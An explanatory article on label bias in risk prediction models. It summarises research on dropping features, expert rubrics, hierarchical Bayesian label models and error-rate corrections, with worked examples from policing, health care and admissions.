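Giving a model less information can sometimes improve it, even if its label stays the same. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, prove when this works. Extra information generally improves predictions when the label is correct, but if the label is biased, it can worsen predictions of the target outcome while improving predictions of the label.

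In a hypothetical example, two people each have two past arrests. One lives in an area where police make an arrest for half of all offences, and the other lives in an area where they make an arrest for a quarter. People in both areas commit an average of four offences a year. Each person's offending next year will be halfway between their own past level and that average.

| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
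|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 2 | 2 |
| Past offences these arrests imply | 4 | 8 |
| Expected offences next year | 4 | 6 |
| Expected arrests next year | 2 | 1.5 |

If a model uses the neighbourhood as an input, it correctly predicts more arrests for the first person, but a judge who reads this as a prediction of crime will rank the two people in the wrong order. A model that uses only their past arrests gives them the same score, which is a smaller error.

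The general rule is to drop a feature $Z$ if, among people with the same values of the other features $X$, it is correlated with the label in one direction and with the target outcome in the other. To see why, let $V$ be the average variance that $Z$ adds to the predictions for people with the same $X$, and let $C$ be the average covariance between these predictions and $Y^*$. Including $Z$ changes the mean squared error on the target outcome by

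$$V - 2C$$

If the label is correct, $C$ equals $V$ and the feature reduces the error. If $C$ is zero or negative, the feature can only increase the error. In the example, with equal numbers of people in each area, $V$ is about 0.06 and $C$ is −0.25, so including the neighbourhood adds about 0.56 to the error. Dropping a feature can also help when $C$ is positive but small, so the sign rule doesn't identify every harmful feature. The rule assumes that the predictions are linear in $Z$, which always holds for a yes-or-no feature.

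A developer can calculate a feature's correlation with the label but usually has to assume its correlation with the true outcome. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed this with records of 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large US county. They trained one model on age and number of past arrests, and another on those two features plus whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Since nobody had recorded actual offending, they simulated it under different assumptions. The smaller model predicted offending better if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others with the same age and record, while the larger model did better if they were sufficiently more likely to offend. A developer can't tell from the arrest data alone which assumption is right.

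They had more direct evidence for the care programme, using the synthetic patient records that Obermeyer and colleagues released. Both of their models predicted cost. One used 150 features, and the other used only the 128 that described patients' current health, leaving out past costs and demographics. At every programme size they tried, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, though this measure of need again counted only diagnosed illness. A health system that couldn't replace its cost label could therefore still have reduced the harm.

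### Features built from experts' criteria

Dropping features one at a time is impractical when the input is text. Many developers convert documents into *embeddings*, long lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent each document's content. No single number stands for gender or neighbourhood, so developers have no obvious feature to remove.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, studied this problem with 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. Admissions officers had scored each application from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as the truth, then created biased labels by raising men's scores and lowering women's by randomly varying amounts. The average change, $b$, ranged from 0 to 2.5 points, so the average gap added between men and women was as large as 5 points.

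They first trained models on embeddings of the applicants' essays, CVs, transcripts and reference letters, without gender as an input. Another model could identify an applicant's gender from the embeddings with an AUC of 99.6%. To measure the effect, Isley and colleagues rewrote each application in a male and a female version, changing names, pronouns and similar clues. They show that if the bias depends only on gender, the gap between a model's predictions for the two versions is

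$$\text{gap without added bias} + 2b \times 0.91$$

where 0.91 is how much switching versions changes the estimated probability that the applicant is male. The models therefore inherited about 91% of the bias. If the programme had admitted the 20% of applicants with the highest predictions, the share of women would have fallen almost to zero at $b = 2.5$. The average true score of the admitted class would have fallen too.

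The researchers compared several ways to prevent this:

- *Redaction* removes names, pronouns and other signs of gender before creating the embeddings. A model could still identify gender with an AUC of 81.3%, so bias could still get through.
- *Orthogonalization* adjusts the embeddings so that they are uncorrelated with gender. This pushes the class towards demographic parity. The admitted class had lower true scores than under the researchers' own method, and moderate bias remained.
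- *Marginalization* averages the predictions for the male and female versions. The embedding models slightly favoured women before the researchers added any bias, probably because gender stood in for qualifications that the embeddings missed. Averaging removed this advantage, which left fewer women in the class and lowered its quality.

For their own method, the researchers worked with admissions officers to list 396 features that should count, such as grades in particular courses, years of work experience and the strength of each reference, and used a language model to extract them from the applications. Predictions based on this *rubric* showed almost no gap between the male and female versions. At every level of added bias, selecting applicants with the rubric models produced the most gender-balanced class and the highest true scores. Adding the embeddings to the rubric improved predictions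 of the biased labels but worsened predictions of the true scores, as Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' theory would suggest.

The experiment favours the rubric in one respect, because the researchers based it on the officers' own scoring guide and revised it when early predictions differed sharply from the officers' judgement. Such a rubric should reproduce the officers' scores well, but those scores may not identify the best students. When the researchers judged the classes by previous grades and standardised test results instead, the rubric did well but was not always the best.

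A rubric also can't remove bias in favor of criteria that the rubric includes. In another simulation, the labels were biased toward applicants who had studied economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men. Because the rubric recorded applicants' subjects, the model learned to favor those subjects too, and the quality of the class fell as the bias grew.

### Modelling how the label arises

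If a developer knows how a label goes wrong, it may be better to keep a troublesome feature and use it to correct the label. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) does this with a two-layer model. The first layer describes how people's features relate to the true outcome, which the model treats as unknown, and the second describes how that outcome leads to the label. Prior distributions express what the developer already believes about each unknown quantity, and the data update these beliefs.

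Mikhaeil and colleagues applied this to diabetes in a US health survey, where the label was whether a doctor had ever diagnosed the person. They assumed that nobody has a false diagnosis, that doctors diagnose diabetes only above a certain level of underlying severity, and that this level is higher for people without insurance. Earlier research had found that about 29% of people with diabetes but no insurance were undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance.

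In this model, the log-odds of a diagnosis are lower than the log-odds of having diabetes by 0.38 for uninsured people and 0.21 for insured people. If an uninsured person and an insured person each have a 20% chance of a recorded diagnosis, their estimated chances of having diabetes are about 27% and 24%, respectively.

The survey also measured blood sugar, so the researchers could check the results. Ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated the risk in both groups. Leaving out insurance status improved their predictions, consistent with Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' rule, but the two-layer model did better still. Its predicted risks were close to the actual ones in both groups, although overall accuracy rose only from 85.8% to 86.2%.

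The correction depends on the figures of 29% and 16%, which the developer could not have learned from the diagnoses. The policing example has the same difficulty. Let $a$ be the direct effect of neighbourhood on arrests, $g$ its effect on offending, and $h$ the effect of offending on arrests. The data reveal only the total link between neighbourhood and arrests:

$$a + gh$$

If the total is 0.4, the neighbourhood may affect only policing ($a=0.4$, $g=0$), or it may also affect offending ($a=0.2$, $g=0.5$, $h=0.4$). The developer has to supply strong prior beliefs about $g$ and $h$. When Mikhaeil and colleagues used roughly correct priors in a simulation, the predictions were better than those of ordinary models with or without the neighbourhood, and almost as good as those of a model trained on true offending. When they used a wrong value of $g$, the errors again depended on where people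 lived. They doubt that anyone can estimate $g$ for real crime, so the model is more useful there for showing how predictions change with different assumptions.

### Errors that depend on the decision

A label's errors may also depend on the decision. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, reanalysed the cost label from the care programme. Among all patients, 37% of those with low medical need had high costs, and 38% of those with high need had low costs. Among enrolled patients, the figures were 64% and 13%. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that closer supervision leads to more spending at any level of need. But the programme enrolled people because of their predicted costs, so they might have had higher costs than other patients even without it.

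For patients who receive decision $d$, let $f_d$ be the share of true negatives with a positive label, and $m_d$ the share of true positives with a negative label. If $q$ is a patient's chance of a positive label under that decision and $q^*$ their chance of a positive true outcome, then

$$q = (1-m_d)\,q^* + f_d\,(1-q^*) \qquad\text{so}\qquad q^* = \frac{q-f_d}{1-f_d-m_d}$$

If $f_d$ is 10% and $m_d$ is 30%, a patient with a 40% chance of a positive label has a 50% chance of a positive true outcome.

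Guerdan and colleagues build this correction into training by changing the loss. Write $\ell_1$ for the loss on a prediction if the correct answer is positive, and $\ell_0$ if it is negative. With the same error rates, a positive label incurs a loss of $1.5\ell_1 - 0.5\ell_0$ and a negative label a loss of about $1.17\ell_0 - 0.17\ell_1$. A patient whose true outcome is positive has a 70% chance of a positive label and a 30% chance of a negative one, so the expected loss is exactly $\ell_1$. On average, training therefore works as if the labels were correct. The method trains on people who received decision $d$ and gives more weight to those who were unlikely to receive it, so that the weighted group represents everyone.

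If the developer doesn't know the error rates, they can work them out from two *anchors*, which are points where they know the true chance of the condition and can observe the recorded chance. If some patients certainly don't have the condition, the lowest recorded chance equals $f_d$. If some certainly have it, the highest recorded chance equals $1-m_d$. The true base rate can also serve as an anchor.

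A false anchor can make an accurate label seem inaccurate. Guerdan and colleagues used data from a lottery for public health insurance in Oregon to predict chronic illness. Among people who did not win the lottery, the highest true risk they estimated was about 85%. A developer who assumed that somebody's risk was 100% would conclude that even a perfect label missed 15% of ill people. When the researchers added known errors to the labels, the correction worked poorly with this assumption, but well when they combined the lowest-risk anchor with the true base rate. Without the true outcome, a developer can't test which anchors are true.

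Both parts of the correction mattered in simulated data. With the correct error rates, the corrected model was 73% to 75% accurate at predicting what would happen without treatment, compared with 77% for a model trained on the true outcome. Accuracy fell to between 65% and 69% when the researchers had to estimate the error rates and weights. A model trained on the true outcomes that ignored the effect of treatment was about 61% accurate.

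The method assumes that, for each decision, the error rates are the same for everyone. This assumption is false for the cost label, and Guerdan and colleagues suggest combining their method with one that allows error rates to differ between groups. They also assume no confounding.

### What a developer has to know

| Method | Outside information it needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compare groups on other outcomes | Another outcome with different flaws from the label's | Both outcomes may understate the same group |
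| Ask experts to judge a sample again | Careful judgements from people who know the standard | The experts may share the labellers' bias |
| Test discriminant validity | A list of acceptable and unacceptable outcomes | Base rates can decide the result |
| Leave out a feature | The direction of its link with the target, given the other features | The assumed direction may be wrong |
| Use experts' criteria | Agreement on what should count | The criteria, or the weights learned for them, may be biased |
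| Model how the label arises | How often the label is wrong, and for whom | Wrong figures can create new disparities |
| Correct for errors under each decision | Error rates for each decision, or two anchors | A false anchor distorts every prediction |

If a better label is available, training on it is simpler than any of these repairs. The care algorithm's manufacturer did this when it combined health with cost. Otherwise, the best choice depends on what the developer knows. Leaving out a feature requires knowing only the direction of a relationship, but it can't recover the true level of risk. The last two methods can recover it, but they need numerical inputs. Reweighting and fairness constraints need an assumption about how the groups really compare.

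A small sample of true outcomes can provide much of this information. Suppose a health system gives blood tests to 1,000 randomly chosen uninsured people and finds that 140 have diabetes, 41 of whom had no diagnosis. The estimated share of missed cases is then 29%, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. This sample is probably too small to train a good model of diabetes but large enough to improve a correction. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest using such samples to decide which features to keep.

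No test reliably shows who has committed a crime. Victim surveys and self-reports cover only some crimes and have errors of their own, so a developer of a criminal risk score may have only a range of plausible error rates for the labels. Reporting bounds on the score's performance is then safer than correcting each person's prediction with a single guess at those rates.
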